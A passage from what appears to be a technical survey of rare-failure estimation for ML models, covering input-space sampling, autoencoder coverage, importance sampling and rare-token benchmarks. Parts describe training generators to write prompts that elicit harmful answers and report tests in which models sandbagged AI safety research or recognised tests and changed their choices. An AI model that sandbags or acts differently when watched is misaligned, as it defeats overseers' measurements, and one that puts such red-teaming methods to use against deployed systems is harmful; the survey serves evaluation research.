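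Liu and colleagues infer that models with more capacity generally give a low NLL to more texts, but the evidence is weak. The larger toy model has fewer inputs than the smaller one, and the two Llama models both have about 7 billion parameters, so the main support is the figure of 29.84.

### Why each model gives the other's texts a higher NLL

At 25 tokens, GPT-2 medium gave a higher NLL than GPT-2 small to about 98% of the texts sampled from the small model, and the small model gave a higher NLL than medium to about 99% of the texts sampled from medium. Much of this gap could come from how the method selects texts rather than from a deep difference between the models. Most of the texts in a model's band are only just inside its upper edge, and many of them got in because that model's NLL for them happens to be slightly low.

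Suppose two equally good models each estimate a text's true NLL with an independent random error that has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the number of texts grows twelvefold with each 0.1 increase in NLL. About 96% of the texts sampled from either model would then get a higher NLL from the other model. The toy experiment's results may be more balanced because its strings are short and its counts rise less steeply.

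A different pattern appears when one model is a copy of the other. Liu and colleagues added small random numbers to the weights of GPT-2 small, to imitate someone disguising a stolen model. The altered copy gave almost all of the original's texts a higher NLL than the original did, as a different model would. But the original gave almost all of the copy's texts a lower NLL than the copy did, which did not happen in any comparison of separately trained models. The pattern held for noise with standard deviations of 0.001 and 0.00001. They suggest treating this pattern as a reason to investigate possible plagiarism further. They tested only added noise, so training the copy further might produce a different pattern.

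### Deciding which model is better

To judge whether GPT-2 small or medium agrees better with people, Liu and colleagues scored 25-token texts on which the two models' NLLs differed by 0.6 to 1. Texts with a lower NLL under the small model had a precision of 0.56 and a relative recall of 0.32, compared with 0.58 and 0.57 for texts with a lower NLL under the medium model. They conclude that the medium model is better.

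The two precisions are almost equal, so the conclusion depends on recall. Dividing each recall by its precision shows that the medium model has about 1.7 times as many texts in the scored range as the small model (0.57/0.58 against 0.32/0.56). But over all differences, the numbers of such texts are nearly equal, with 1.03 for the medium model for every 1.00 for the small one. The chosen range apparently leaves out more of the small model's texts, whose differences extend to 3.95, while the medium model's extend to 2.55. If the precisions were the same outside the range, the relative recalls would be nearly equal, at 0.56 for the small model and 0.60 for the medium one. GPT-2 medium may well be the better model, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

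### The common scale at 100 tokens

When few texts fall in both bands, the common scale depends on very few observations. The number of shared texts cannot exceed the sum of the table's two middle columns, because one of the two models must give each shared text the lower NLL, which places the text in one of those columns. At 100 tokens both columns round to 0.00, so their sum is below 0.01, while the medium model's total is 29.84. At most 0.034% of the medium model's texts can therefore be shared, or about 34 of 100,000 draws. Several of those draws may be the same text, because the program draws repeatedly from a stored collection.

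The two samples are also inconsistent with each other. Each should contain a fair selection of the same shared texts, with the same values of D, but the reported values run from −2.25 to −0.25 in the small model's sample and from 0.25 to 1.25 in the medium model's. These ranges don't overlap, so each sample lacks the shared texts in the other. The two counts of shared texts therefore cannot provide a common scale, and the figure of 29.84 is unreliable even as a rough estimate.

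Liu and colleagues report a standard deviation of 3.14 for it, but this comes from three runs made after the program had estimated the counts, and it does not include the effect of texts that the Markov chains never reached. That effect could be large, because three printed samples from GPT-2 small at 100 tokens all begin "Katotas draw hugs" and differ in only a few words.

For ordinary language models, an evaluator can avoid shared texts altogether by estimating an absolute count for each model separately. A sequence of N tokens with an average NLL of z has probability e^(−Nz). If a share s of the texts that a model generates at temperature 1 has an average NLL close to z, the input space must contain about s × e^(Nz) such texts. For example, if 1% of a model's 25-token texts have an average NLL between 3.99 and 4.00, there are between 2 × 10⁴¹ and 3 × 10⁴¹ of them. The estimate requires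 enough generated texts near the upper edge of the band, where most of the inputs are, but an evaluator can generate them independently, without a Markov chain. Checking the ratios in the table this way would take little compute at 25 tokens.

### Choices that people still make

Model-diff still depends on human choices, although Liu and colleagues present it as a way to compare models without the bias of hand-made datasets. People choose the sequence length, the band, the range of differences to score and the standard for a good text. These choices can determine the result. In the example with three bins, leaving out the largest bin raises precision from 0.204 to 0.603 without any change to the model.

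Liu and colleagues reply that the method works for any band. An evaluator can therefore report results for several bands. If the better model changes when the upper limit moves slightly, the comparison has no clear winner. Liu and colleagues also argue that generating the test inputs with another model would add that model's unknown biases, whereas a sampler is transparent and comes with estimates of convergence. They respond to concerns about sampling quality by saying that better samplers will improve the results without changing the analysis. The formulas would indeed stay the same, but a published ratio is still unreliable if its samples had not converged.

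The method's best use at present may be to find kinds of input that nobody thought to test. Among the 25-token texts with the largest differences, GPT-2 medium gave higher NLLs to text resembling database entries, and GPT-2 small gave higher NLLs to text about media decoders and PCIe, a standard for connecting computer parts. A benchmark designer would probably not have thought of either kind. An evaluator could collect real documents of both kinds and check whether the difference persists. This check doesn't require an estimate of how many such texts exist.

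## Using generative models to propose test inputs

A generative model is a network trained to produce new examples that resemble its training data, such as faces, street scenes or questions to a chatbot. Its outputs are usually plausible, whereas the Markov chains in Liu and colleagues' digit experiment started from real digits and ended at noise. Draws can also be independent, so the error formulas for direct Monte Carlo apply and there is no chain to mix. Once the generator is trained, each draw takes very little compute.

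The evaluation covers only inputs that the generator produces. If a face generator was trained only on photographs of people without glasses, even a million of its faces would give no information about how a model treats people who wear glasses, and the results would not show the omission.

### Dividing up the latent space of an autoencoder

A variational autoencoder has two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the image's position in the latent space, and the decoder turns a position back into an image. Training makes the reconstructions accurate and pushes the positions towards a standard normal distribution in every dimension. Moving along one dimension may then change a single feature, such as the size of an object. An evaluator can generate a new image by decoding a randomly drawn position.

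Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, use the latent space as a map of the realistic inputs. They mainly measure how much of the map an existing test set covers:

1. Discard images that a separate detector judges to be unlike the training data.
2. Encode the rest, and ignore dimensions that carry almost no information.
3. Discard positions outside a shell that holds a chosen share of the normal distribution, such as 99.99%.
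4. Cut each dimension into intervals of equal probability, and note the interval into which each image falls.
5. Count the combinations of intervals that occur in any t dimensions, and divide by the number of possible combinations.

In the worked example, the images are white shapes on a black background. Five informative dimensions with four intervals each give 20 cells for t = 1. One of the four test images is entirely black, so the detector rejects it. The other three cover 11 of the 20 cells, or 55%. Two new positions are enough to cover the remaining nine, and the decoder turns these positions into test images.

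Covering every combination of intervals across all the dimensions is infeasible. One of the autoencoders for CIFAR-10 photographs has 63 informative dimensions, which at 20 intervals each gives about 10⁸² cells. Combinatorial testing, a technique from software engineering, covers combinations of only a few dimensions at a time. Taking three dimensions at a time gives about 318 million combinations of intervals, and a single image covers 39,711 of them.

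Adding variety to a test set raises coverage much more than adding quantity. One test set of shapes in two sizes had a median coverage of 60.6%. Adding about 12,000 images in a third size raised it to 70.9%, while adding about 221,000 images in the original two sizes raised it only to 63.2%. The effect did not appear for rotation, probably because a square looks the same after a quarter turn.

Dola and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and the number of errors that a test set reveals. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each test set contained the previous one plus more images, so neither coverage nor the number of errors could fall. Almost any measure that grows with the test set would have shown a similar correlation. Comparing test sets of equal size would be more informative.

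The percentages can also make a test set look less complete than it is. The 10,000 MNIST test images covered 59% of the three-way combinations in one autoencoder, but a random sample of 10,000 from the normal distribution would cover only about 71%, because each combination has a probability of 1 in 8,000. The result also depends on the autoencoder, so percentages from different ones are not comparable.

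The most serious gap comes from the training data. The autoencoder learns from the same images as the network under test, so any kind of image missing from those data is also missing from the map, and the network is most likely to fail on such images. The detector can widen the gap by rejecting realistic images. For handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, it rejected the vast majority of images whose brightness a test program had altered, although a badly adjusted scanner could easily produce such images.

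### Drawing failures in proportion to a reward

An autoencoder proposes ordinary inputs, most of which the model handles correctly. Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, can propose inputs that are likely to cause failures. The evaluator gives each input x a positive reward R(x), and training aims to make the generator's probability p(x) satisfy

Z p(x) = R(x) for every x

where Z is a single number that the program learns along with the generator. Since the probabilities add up to 1, Z must equal the sum of all the rewards. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, train a small language model in this way to write prompts that elicit harmful answers from another model. For each prompt that it tries, training reduces the squared error (log(Z p(x)/R(x)))².

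Suppose only three prompts exist, with rewards of 5, 3 and 2. A generator that satisfies the condition produces them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. One that maximises the average reward produces the first prompt every time, so it is useless for finding all the ways a model fails.

In practice, the reward R combines a classifier's estimate of how harmful the tested model's answers are with the probability of the prompt under an ordinary language model. The harm estimate is averaged over several answers because they vary, and the prompt probability discourages gibberish. The target is therefore an energy-based distribution like those in the Markov chain section, with log R in place of f/T. A trained flow network generates each prompt directly instead of reaching it by repeatedly changing an earlier one, as a Markov chain does.

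Flow networks differ less from reward maximisation in theory than in practice. Reinforcement learning for this task usually includes a penalty for straying from ordinary language, which makes its ideal solution a spread-out distribution too. Lee and colleagues note that for sequences, flow networks are equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning that rewards randomness. One practical advantage of a flow network is that it can learn from any stored prompt, including successful ones it no longer produces.

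The flow network alone had a low success rate against models with safety training, so Lee and colleagues added a second stage. They retrained the original language model on the successful, fluent prompts from the first stage. They compared the methods on Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, and then tried the same prompts on ten other models.

| Method | Harmful answers from Gemma 2B | Range over ten other models |
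|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE (maximises reward) | 98.5% | 0% on nine, 90.8% on one |
| PPO with a bonus for novelty | 0% | 0% |
| Flow network | 11.6% | 4.5% to 43.6% |
| Flow network with retraining | 85.2% | 22.9% to 77.2% |

REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, found essentially one prompt and repeated it. Lee and colleagues measured variety by the average cosine distance between numerical representations of the prompts, which is 0 for identical prompts and close to 1 for unrelated ones. Against Llama 2 7B, the two-stage method's prompts had a distance of 0.68 and a success rate of 63%. When the researchers used PPO to collect the prompts instead, the distance rose to 0.85, but no prompt worked.

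The second stage treats all the collected prompts as equally important. This is a drawback for evaluators because the final generator no longer samples prompts in proportion to their reward. How often it produces a given kind of failure depends partly on how often the first stage happened to find that kind.

Even perfect training would not guarantee variety. Lee and colleagues give three grammatical prompts that the classifier scored almost equally, but whose log rewards for natural language were about −26, −83 and −88. A perfectly trained generator would produce the first more than 10²⁴ times as often as either of the others.

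*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) found that flow networks still settle on a few easy kinds of failure. The three flow-network prompts printed in the paper are all about finding out where somebody lives. The paper's method periodically trains the target model to refuse the prompts found so far, then restarts the generator from scratch. The old prompts no longer earn a reward, so the generator has to find different ones. Prompts from this method succeeded 31.28% of the time against a model trained to refuse the plain flow network's prompts, while the plain network's prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time in the reverse test. The method needed only 6% more computation. Evaluators should rerun the prompts on the original model, because the later rounds attack an altered version of it.

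Training can also be unstable, partly because the harm scores are noisy and Z is hard to learn. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) removes Z by comparing prompts in pairs. If the condition holds for two prompts, the ratio of their probabilities equals the ratio of their rewards, and Z cancels as it does in the Metropolis-Hastings rule. Comparing pairs removes one source of collapse, but a generator can still miss failures it has never encountered.

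### Test scenarios written by language models

A large language model can write tests from a description alone, with no special training. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic tool of the same name that starts from a configuration file called a seed, which names a behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, and may include example conversations. One model works out what to look for and writes detailed scenarios. It then plays the user and any software tools in a conversation with the model under test. A judge model then scores the behaviour from 1 to 10.

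Gupta and colleagues mainly report the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7. For each of four behaviours and 16 models, they generated three sets of 100 conversations, 19,200 in total. Each rate applies only to the conversations that one particular model would create from one seed while trying to bring out the behaviour. Those conversations have no fixed relation to what users ask, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the true prevalence is generally unknown.

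In one of Bloom's tests for deliberately poor work on AI safety research, an ordinary Claude model showed the behaviour in 14% of scenarios. Bloom's automated summary called this a reassuringly low base rate, but every scenario had been written to provoke the behaviour, so the figure isn't a base rate for ordinary research work. That rate could be far lower, or higher if real projects offer temptations that the scenarios lack.

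Comparisons between models are more reliable. Gupta and colleagues instructed models to show ten unusual behaviours, and for nine of these, Bloom distinguished the instructed model from the same model without the instructions. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model also showed at a high rate. Scores from the judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 conversations.

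The generator can still change the result. When GPT-5 conducted the conversations, it drew out little of the tendency to become more and more cheerful. The instructed and ordinary models differed by about 1 point, compared with about 6 for other generators. In a test of political bias, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral questions, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. The ranking of four Claude models by how much they favoured themselves also changed with the evaluator's reasoning effort, although Sonnet 4.5 ranked as least biased in nearly every setting.

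Some later work chooses the generator by how strongly it draws out the target behaviours. *CuBEs* (2026), a set of tests for behaviour in different cultural settings, compared seven models as simulated users on this measure. It adopted Gemini 3 Flash, which nearly matched the best score at the lowest cost. Choosing a generator this way is sensible for finding failures, but it raises the reported rates by design. The judge in that comparison was also a Gemini 3 Flash model, which may have biased the scores in Gemini 3 Flash's favour.

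A large number of conversations can make a result look more precise than it is. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash writes ten inputs per behaviour in a single batch, and the tested model answers each one ten times. If the model always behaves the same way on a given input, those 100 answers contain no more information about other inputs than ten would. For a behaviour that appears in 30% of answers, the standard error is then about 14 percentage points, compared with 5 for 100 independent answers. Bloom can be set up similarly, so that 50 tests can be ten scenarios plus four variations of each.

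Researchers have tried to check for lost variety by measuring how similar the generated inputs are to each other. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.42 among 160 generated scenarios about handling private information, and 0.66 among those from the same sector. Low similarity rules out a set of near-copies, but it doesn't show whether the generator misses whole kinds of scenario. A later section on checking a finished run covers statistics for that problem.

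Changing the generator is a better test. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write scenarios for four topics and GPT-5.4 for three others, and found that each model family showed the same characteristic patterns across all seven topics. That is encouraging, but no topic had scenarios from both generators, so the design cannot separate the effect of the generator from that of the topic. Having both generators write scenarios for every topic would fix this.

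Anthropic's work in 2026 has concentrated on realism. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new scenarios to Petri, Bloom's companion tool, which explores a model's behaviour broadly instead of measuring one trait. It also added measures to make tests harder to recognise. In March, Anthropic introduced a "realism win rate", which measures how hard Petri's transcripts are to distinguish from real use. That month it also introduced a method that searches for categories of user questions that reliably cause bad behaviour. A category is more useful than a single prompt because an evaluator can look up how often real users ask questions of that kind.

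Models still sometimes recognise that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a finding by Anthropic's investigators that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a substantive choice, in 43% of automated audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this changed the models' behaviour, so readers cannot tell whether the measured rates of behaviour are too low or too high.

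### When a generator supports a probability estimate

Importance sampling can estimate a failure probability from generated failures, but only if the evaluator can compute each input's probability under both the generator and the reference distribution, and the generator can produce every possible failure.

A flow network that generates text meets the first requirement for the generator, because the probability of a prompt is the product of its token probabilities. In principle, it can usually generate any sequence, unless the program discards improbable tokens at each step, as many do. That is of little use for an input that would take a billion draws to generate.

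Suppose a model has two kinds of failure, each with a reference probability of one in a million. The generator produces the first kind in half of its draws and the second once in a billion. A run of 10,000 draws will almost certainly contain only the first kind. Reweighting then gives an estimate of one in a million with an apparent error of about 1%, although the true rate is two in a million. The method is still correct on average, but only because about one run in 100,000 includes the second kind and gives an estimate near 10%, and no evaluator will repeat the run that many times.

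The probability that an autoencoder produces a particular image is hard to compute because it involves a sum over all the latent positions that could have produced that image. The evaluator can avoid this calculation by using the generator's own output as the reference distribution. The share of failures among random decoded images is then a valid estimate of the failure rate, but only for that generator's images. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines its own distribution of prompts before using its method, RareTrap, to search for rare failures.

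Bloom's conversations meet neither requirement in practice. Their probability depends on several stages of writing and on the tested model's replies, and nobody has specified a reference distribution for the scenarios. Bloom produces a list of examples and a rate that is meaningful for comparing models under the same seed. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) likewise argues that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means that it scored better on tests that somebody built.

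### The objection to outside generators

Liu and colleagues argue in OmniInput that an outside generator is also an untested black box. A model may pass every generated test because the generator doesn't produce the kinds of input the model gets wrong.

Inputs found by following the tested model's output values are mostly unnatural, as many of the samples from the digit and film-review classifiers were. Such inputs can expose a weakness that no generator's inputs would have revealed, but they provide little evidence about the failures users will encounter.

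The objection is strongest when the generator's probabilities are unknown. If the evaluator can compute them, reweighting corrects for the generator's preferences even if nobody understands those preferences. The remaining risk is missing failures caused by inputs that the generator almost never produces. This correction isn't available for Bloom and similar tools, so an evaluator who uses them should have models from at least two developers write scenarios for every behaviour, and report the results separately. Different results would show that the measured rate depends on which model wrote the scenarios. Even if the results agree, the models could still miss the same failures, because language models learn from much of the same text.

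## Estimating rare failures by reweighting samples

With a good proposal distribution, importance sampling can estimate a failure rate of one in a million from a few thousand weighted draws, while direct Monte Carlo needs hundreds of millions. Finding a good proposal is hard when nobody has yet seen the model fail.

### The estimator and its error

Let r(x) be the probability of input x under the reference distribution and q(x) its probability under the proposal. Let F(x) be 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing each term of the failure probability by q(x) leaves it unchanged:

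p = Σ r(x) F(x) = Σ q(x) × [r(x)/q(x)] × F(x)

The second sum is an average over draws from q, in which a failure scores its weight w(x) = r(x)/q(x) and any other input scores 0. The estimate from n independent draws is therefore

p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) F(xᵢ)

Its error depends on w̄, the average weight of the failures when they occur in their natural proportions, as they do under the reference distribution:

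relative error = √((w̄/p − 1)/n)

If q is the reference distribution, every weight is 1 and the formula reduces to the one for direct Monte Carlo. If w̄ is 0.01, about a hundredth as many draws give the same precision as direct Monte Carlo. The smallest possible w̄ is p, which makes the error zero. Only the proposal q*(x) = r(x)F(x)/p, the unattainable ideal from the first section, achieves this.

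Because w̄ is an average, a few failures with large weights can raise it sharply. If 1% of failures have a weight of 100, w̄ is at least 1, and the method is no better than direct Monte Carlo, however well the proposal covers the other 99%.

### Measuring a one-in-a-million failure with 4,000 draws

The earlier template "Can a patient aged [age] take [drug] with [drug]?" allows 80 ages and 500 drugs in each drug gap, which gives 20 million equally likely questions. Suppose a model answers dangerously only when one particular drug fills the first drug gap, another fills the second, and the patient is between 70 and 89. Only 20 questions meet these conditions, so the failure probability is 10⁻⁶.

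An evaluator who suspects these two drugs can use a proposal that gives each of them a probability of 1/2 in its gap and leaves the ages equally likely. One draw in 16 is then a failure. Each failing question has a probability of 1/320 under the proposal and 1 in 20 million under the reference distribution, so its weight is 0.000016. If 4,000 draws produce 262 failures, the estimate is

p̂ = 262 × 0.000016 / 4,000 = 1.05 × 10⁻⁶

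The relative error is about 6%. Direct Monte Carlo would need about 267 million draws for the same precision, and listing every question would take 20 million.

Reweighting reduces the number of draws needed because the evaluator knows which drugs to favour. In 4,000 draws, an evaluator who suspected only the first drug would expect one failure, too few for a useful estimate, and one who suspected neither drug would expect 0.004 failures.

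### Wu and Hilton's benchmark of rare tokens

Wu and Hilton posed this problem for language models in 2024 and published their study at the ICLR conference in 2025. They used three small transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The eight input distributions included hexadecimal strings, Spanish words, and Python tokens that always end with a colon. For each distribution, the task was to estimate how often a model ranks a given target token first as the continuation.

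The targets were 256 randomly chosen tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, as estimated from the 2³² random inputs described earlier. Each method could make 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. With that many calls, direct sampling would produce the most common targets 0.66 times on average and the rarest 0.00007 times. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four of the distributions and fixed them before testing them on the other four.

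Two of the four methods use importance sampling. The other two run the model only on ordinary inputs and extrapolate from its activations to outputs it did not produce in those runs.

### Importance sampling with gradients

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) keeps the tokens independent but changes their probabilities:

1. Draw inputs from the current proposal, which starts as the reference distribution.
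2. Compute the gradient of the target token's logit on each input. As in Gibbs-with-Gradients, this gives an estimate of how the logit would change if a different token stood at each position.
3. Average the estimates over many inputs to get a score sᵢ(v) for each token v at each position i.
4. Make the new probability of v at position i proportional to rᵢ(v) exp(sᵢ(v)/T), and repeat.

The temperature T determines how far the proposal moves from the reference distribution. If a token makes up 1% of the reference distribution and scores 2 points higher than every other token, its share rises to about 7% in the proposal at T = 1. The weight of an input is easy to compute because both r(x) and q(x) are products over positions.

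Scoring tokens one at a time misses interactions between them. Suppose the target ranks first only when the last two tokens are identical, and all tokens are equally common. No token is then better than another on average, so they all get the same score and the proposal never improves.

Metropolis-Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) allows for such interactions. It uses a Markov chain to sample whole inputs from

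q(x) = r(x) exp(h(x)/T)/Z

where h(x) is the target token's logit. At each step, the chain picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token there, and accepts or rejects it. Once the chain has found two identical tokens at the end, it can favour them as a pair.

MHIS has two drawbacks. Its successive inputs are correlated, as in any Markov chain, and its weight, Z exp(−h(x)/T), contains the unknown Z. One way to estimate Z is to average exp(−h(x)/T) over the chain's samples, which gives an estimate of 1/Z. But inputs with a low logit contribute most to that average, and the chain seldom visits them, so the estimate can be unstable when T is low.

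### Extrapolating from ordinary inputs

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the activation vector, the list of numbers from which a model's last layer computes its logits:

1. Record the activation vectors for n random inputs from the reference distribution.
2. Whiten them, which means rescaling them so that their components are uncorrelated and equally variable.
3. Find the shortest whitened vector for which the target token would rank first, and take its direction.
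4. Split every recorded vector into a part along that direction and a remainder.
5. Combine each of the n parts with each of the n remainders, and calculate the share of the n² combinations in which the target ranks first.

Suppose the target ranks first only when the part and the remainder are both unusually favourable, each of which happens once in 30,000 inputs. If the two are independent, the true probability is about 10⁻⁹. A sample of 65,536 inputs contains about two favourable parts and two favourable remainders, almost certainly on different inputs. Recombining them gives four successes in 65,536² combinations, an estimate of about 10⁻⁹. There are 2³² combinations, as many as the inputs Wu and Hilton ran to find the true values. The program can avoid checking each one by sorting the parts and finding the range that succeeds with each remainder.

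The method can therefore estimate the probability of an output without finding an input that produces it. Whitening makes the two parts uncorrelated, but they may still be dependent. The estimate is too high if favourable parts and remainders occur together less often than they would if independent, and too low if they occur together more often.

The baseline, Gaussian Logit Difference, measures how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit and assumes that this gap follows a normal distribution. If the gap has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2, zero is six standard deviations below the mean, and the probability of a gap of zero or less is about 10⁻⁹. If the standard deviation is 2.4, that probability is about 290 times as high. Small errors in the fitted distribution can therefore cause very large errors in the estimate.

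### How the four methods ranked

Ordinary squared error would be useless for comparing the methods. Estimating 0 when the truth is 10⁻⁹ gives a tiny squared error, although the estimate is uninformative. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura-Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate p̂:

loss = p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

The loss is zero for a correct estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. The larger loss for low estimates suits safety work, where underestimating a danger is usually the worse mistake. However, the loss is infinite for an estimate of zero.

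To avoid infinite losses, Wu and Hilton replaced each method's estimate p̂ with ap̂ᶜ + b before scoring it. They chose a, b and c to minimise the loss on the other target tokens, whose true probabilities they knew.

Both importance sampling methods did better than QLD, which did better than the Gaussian baseline. All four beat direct sampling, which Wu and Hilton represented by the best single constant estimate for all tokens. ITGIS tended to do better on the smallest model, and MHIS on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models being less linear and responding more to combinations of tokens, which only MHIS can favour. That is plausible given how the methods work, but three models with at most four layers are not enough to establish a trend.

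The adjustment also makes the ranking less useful to an evaluator, who would not know the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, retested the methods on the same benchmark without the adjustment. ITGIS and MHIS often found no successful input for the rarest tokens and so returned zero. QLD avoided zeros but usually gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

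Parulekar and Liu replaced the loss with one that stays finite at zero and whose parameter α sets how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates. At α = 2, it is close to the Itakura-Saito loss. At α = 1.5, the penalty for a tenfold error is about the same in either direction. The choice of α changed which method came first. When underestimates were penalized more heavily, QLD beat their own method, which approaches the rare output in stages. When the penalties were about equal, their method did better on the 1-layer and 4-layer models, and the two nearly tied on the 2-layer model.

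An evaluator should therefore decide which kind of error is worse before choosing a method. A zero estimate from ITGIS or MHIS should count as a failed search, not as evidence that the output is extremely rare. QLD tends to overestimate, which is less dangerous in a safety audit, but this tendency comes from an independence assumption that could cause underestimates on another model. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) still considers methods that examine a model's internals more promising than black-box ones, as a later section discusses.

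Cao, Betancourt and colleagues have since worked on improving the importance sampling methods, in *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in Language Models*, an AAAI 2026 workshop paper. The next section covers work by Angell and colleagues, who reweight random answers instead of random inputs.

### Learning where a model fails in a template

Outputting a single target token is a convenient failure to study, but few users care about it. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models give wrong answers to school mathematics problems that they almost always solve. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000.

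The researchers turned nine problems from GSM8K, a standard set of word problems, into templates with roughly 100,000 versions each. In one, a fish of a given length has a given number of smaller fish attached to it, and the model must calculate their combined length as a percentage of the large fish's. The reference distribution makes all versions equally likely. The models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b with low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers sampled K answers per question from each model, with K between 4 and 24, and counted a failure if the majority answer was wrong or the vote was tied.

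Most failures came from a few values. In a problem about mixing sugar and water, 86% of Qwen's failures occurred when the ratio contained one cup of water, because the model needlessly converted between cups and teaspoons. In a juggling problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. It calculated two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24, although it handled other fractions well.

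The cross-entropy method learns such patterns from the failures themselves. It looks for the proposal q closest to the ideal one, q*, by minimising

KL(q* ‖ q) = Σ q*(x) ln(q*(x)/q(x))

This quantity becomes infinite if q gives no probability to some failure, so it favours proposals that cover all of them. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) uses the same criterion for that reason. If q chooses the value for each gap independently, the solution is simple: each value's probability should equal its share among the failures. Kim and colleagues estimate those shares in ten rounds:

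1. Draw questions from the current proposal, starting with the uniform distribution, and find the failures.
2. Weight each failure by its reference probability divided by its proposal probability.
3. For each gap, calculate the weighted share of failures that have each value.
4. Build the next proposal from 10% of these new shares and 90% of the old proposal.
5. If a round finds no failures, keep the proposal as it is.

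The mixing in step 4 is called smoothing. After ten rounds, 35% of each gap's probability still comes from the original uniform distribution.

Suppose that 86% of failures share one of 15 values, and the rest are spread evenly over the other 14 values. A proposal that copied these shares exactly would not reduce the number of draws needed. The common failures would have weights of 0.08, but the others would have weights of 6.7, so w̄ would be exactly 1. Drawing the common value 40% of the time would be best and would reduce the number of draws by a factor of 2.8. With the smoothing above, the proposal would draw it about 58% of the time and reduce the number of draws by a factor of 2.4. Favouring several gaps at once can reduce the number further.

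### Savings over uniform sampling

Kim and colleagues compared how many draws each method needed to reach a 99% confidence interval of the same width. The results below use the largest K reported for each model, with 10% of the final proposal taken from the reference distribution.

| Model and problem | Estimated failure rate | Reduction in draws | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, attached fish | 0.061% | 16.4 times | 1.0% |
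| Qwen, sugar and water | 0.020% | 6.9 times | 5.1% |
| Qwen, popcorn | 4.5% | 1.2 times | 0.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b, attached fish | 0.017% | 3.6 times | 3.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b, objects on trays | 0.11% | 4.6 times | 1.4% |
| Gemini, attached fish | 0.033% | 5.3 times | 2.4% |
| Gemini, fruit harvest | 0.095% | 156 times | 0.3% |
| Gemini, popcorn | 2.6% | none | 0.6% |

The median saving across all 17 such combinations of model and problem was a factor of 4.6. For failure rates between 0.01% and 0.1%, the researchers summarise the relative errors as about 1%, but the individual errors range from 0.3% to 5%.

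The factor of 156 arose because practically all of Gemini's failures on the harvest problem involved the same two numbers, apparently 35 and 43, which the model multiplied incorrectly. Only 150 of the 81,000 versions contain both, so a proposal that learns these two values can skip nearly all the other versions. On the popcorn problem, the failures were spread over many values, so the proposal had little to learn. Savings also tended to grow with K, because voting removes occasional errors but leaves those the model repeats. The method is therefore likely to help less with a chatbot that answers only once.

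These savings are best cases for another reason. The researchers tried many sample sizes, repeated each run 100 times, and kept only the settings whose confidence intervals contained the true rate about 99% of the time. An evaluator who doesn't know the true rate cannot choose settings this way.

The templates are also small. At Qwen's failure rate on the fish problem, uniform sampling needs about 16 million draws for a relative error of 1%. A 16.4-fold reduction still leaves nearly a million draws, but the template has only 90,000 versions. An evaluator could ask every question once and use the remaining draws to repeat the questions that produced failures. Each draw also represents K answers, which the researchers took from a stored collection to save computation. The method should be most valuable for templates with billions of versions, but nobody can check its estimates there by listing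 every question, as Kim and colleagues could.

The lowest failure rate the study estimated was 0.017%, which is 17 times the five-nines rate. For the pairs without failures, the researchers report an upper limit of 0.00053%, based on a million draws. Those draws reused stored answers, so they are weaker evidence than a million fresh ones.

If failures were rarer, the first round might find none to learn from. With a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 and 10,000 draws, the chance of that is 90%. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) describes the usual cross-entropy method, which instead learns from a chosen share of the samples, those that come closest to failing. Marking answers only right or wrong doesn't measure how close the model came to failing, so evaluators would need a finer score.

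Even so, the estimates show differences that are hard to see in ordinary accuracy. All three models solve over 99.9% of the fish problems, but with 16 votes Qwen fails 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss-20b. Which model is more reliable also depends on the problem. On the one about objects on trays, gpt-oss-20b fails on 0.16% of versions, while the researchers found no failures for Qwen.

### A procedure for evaluators

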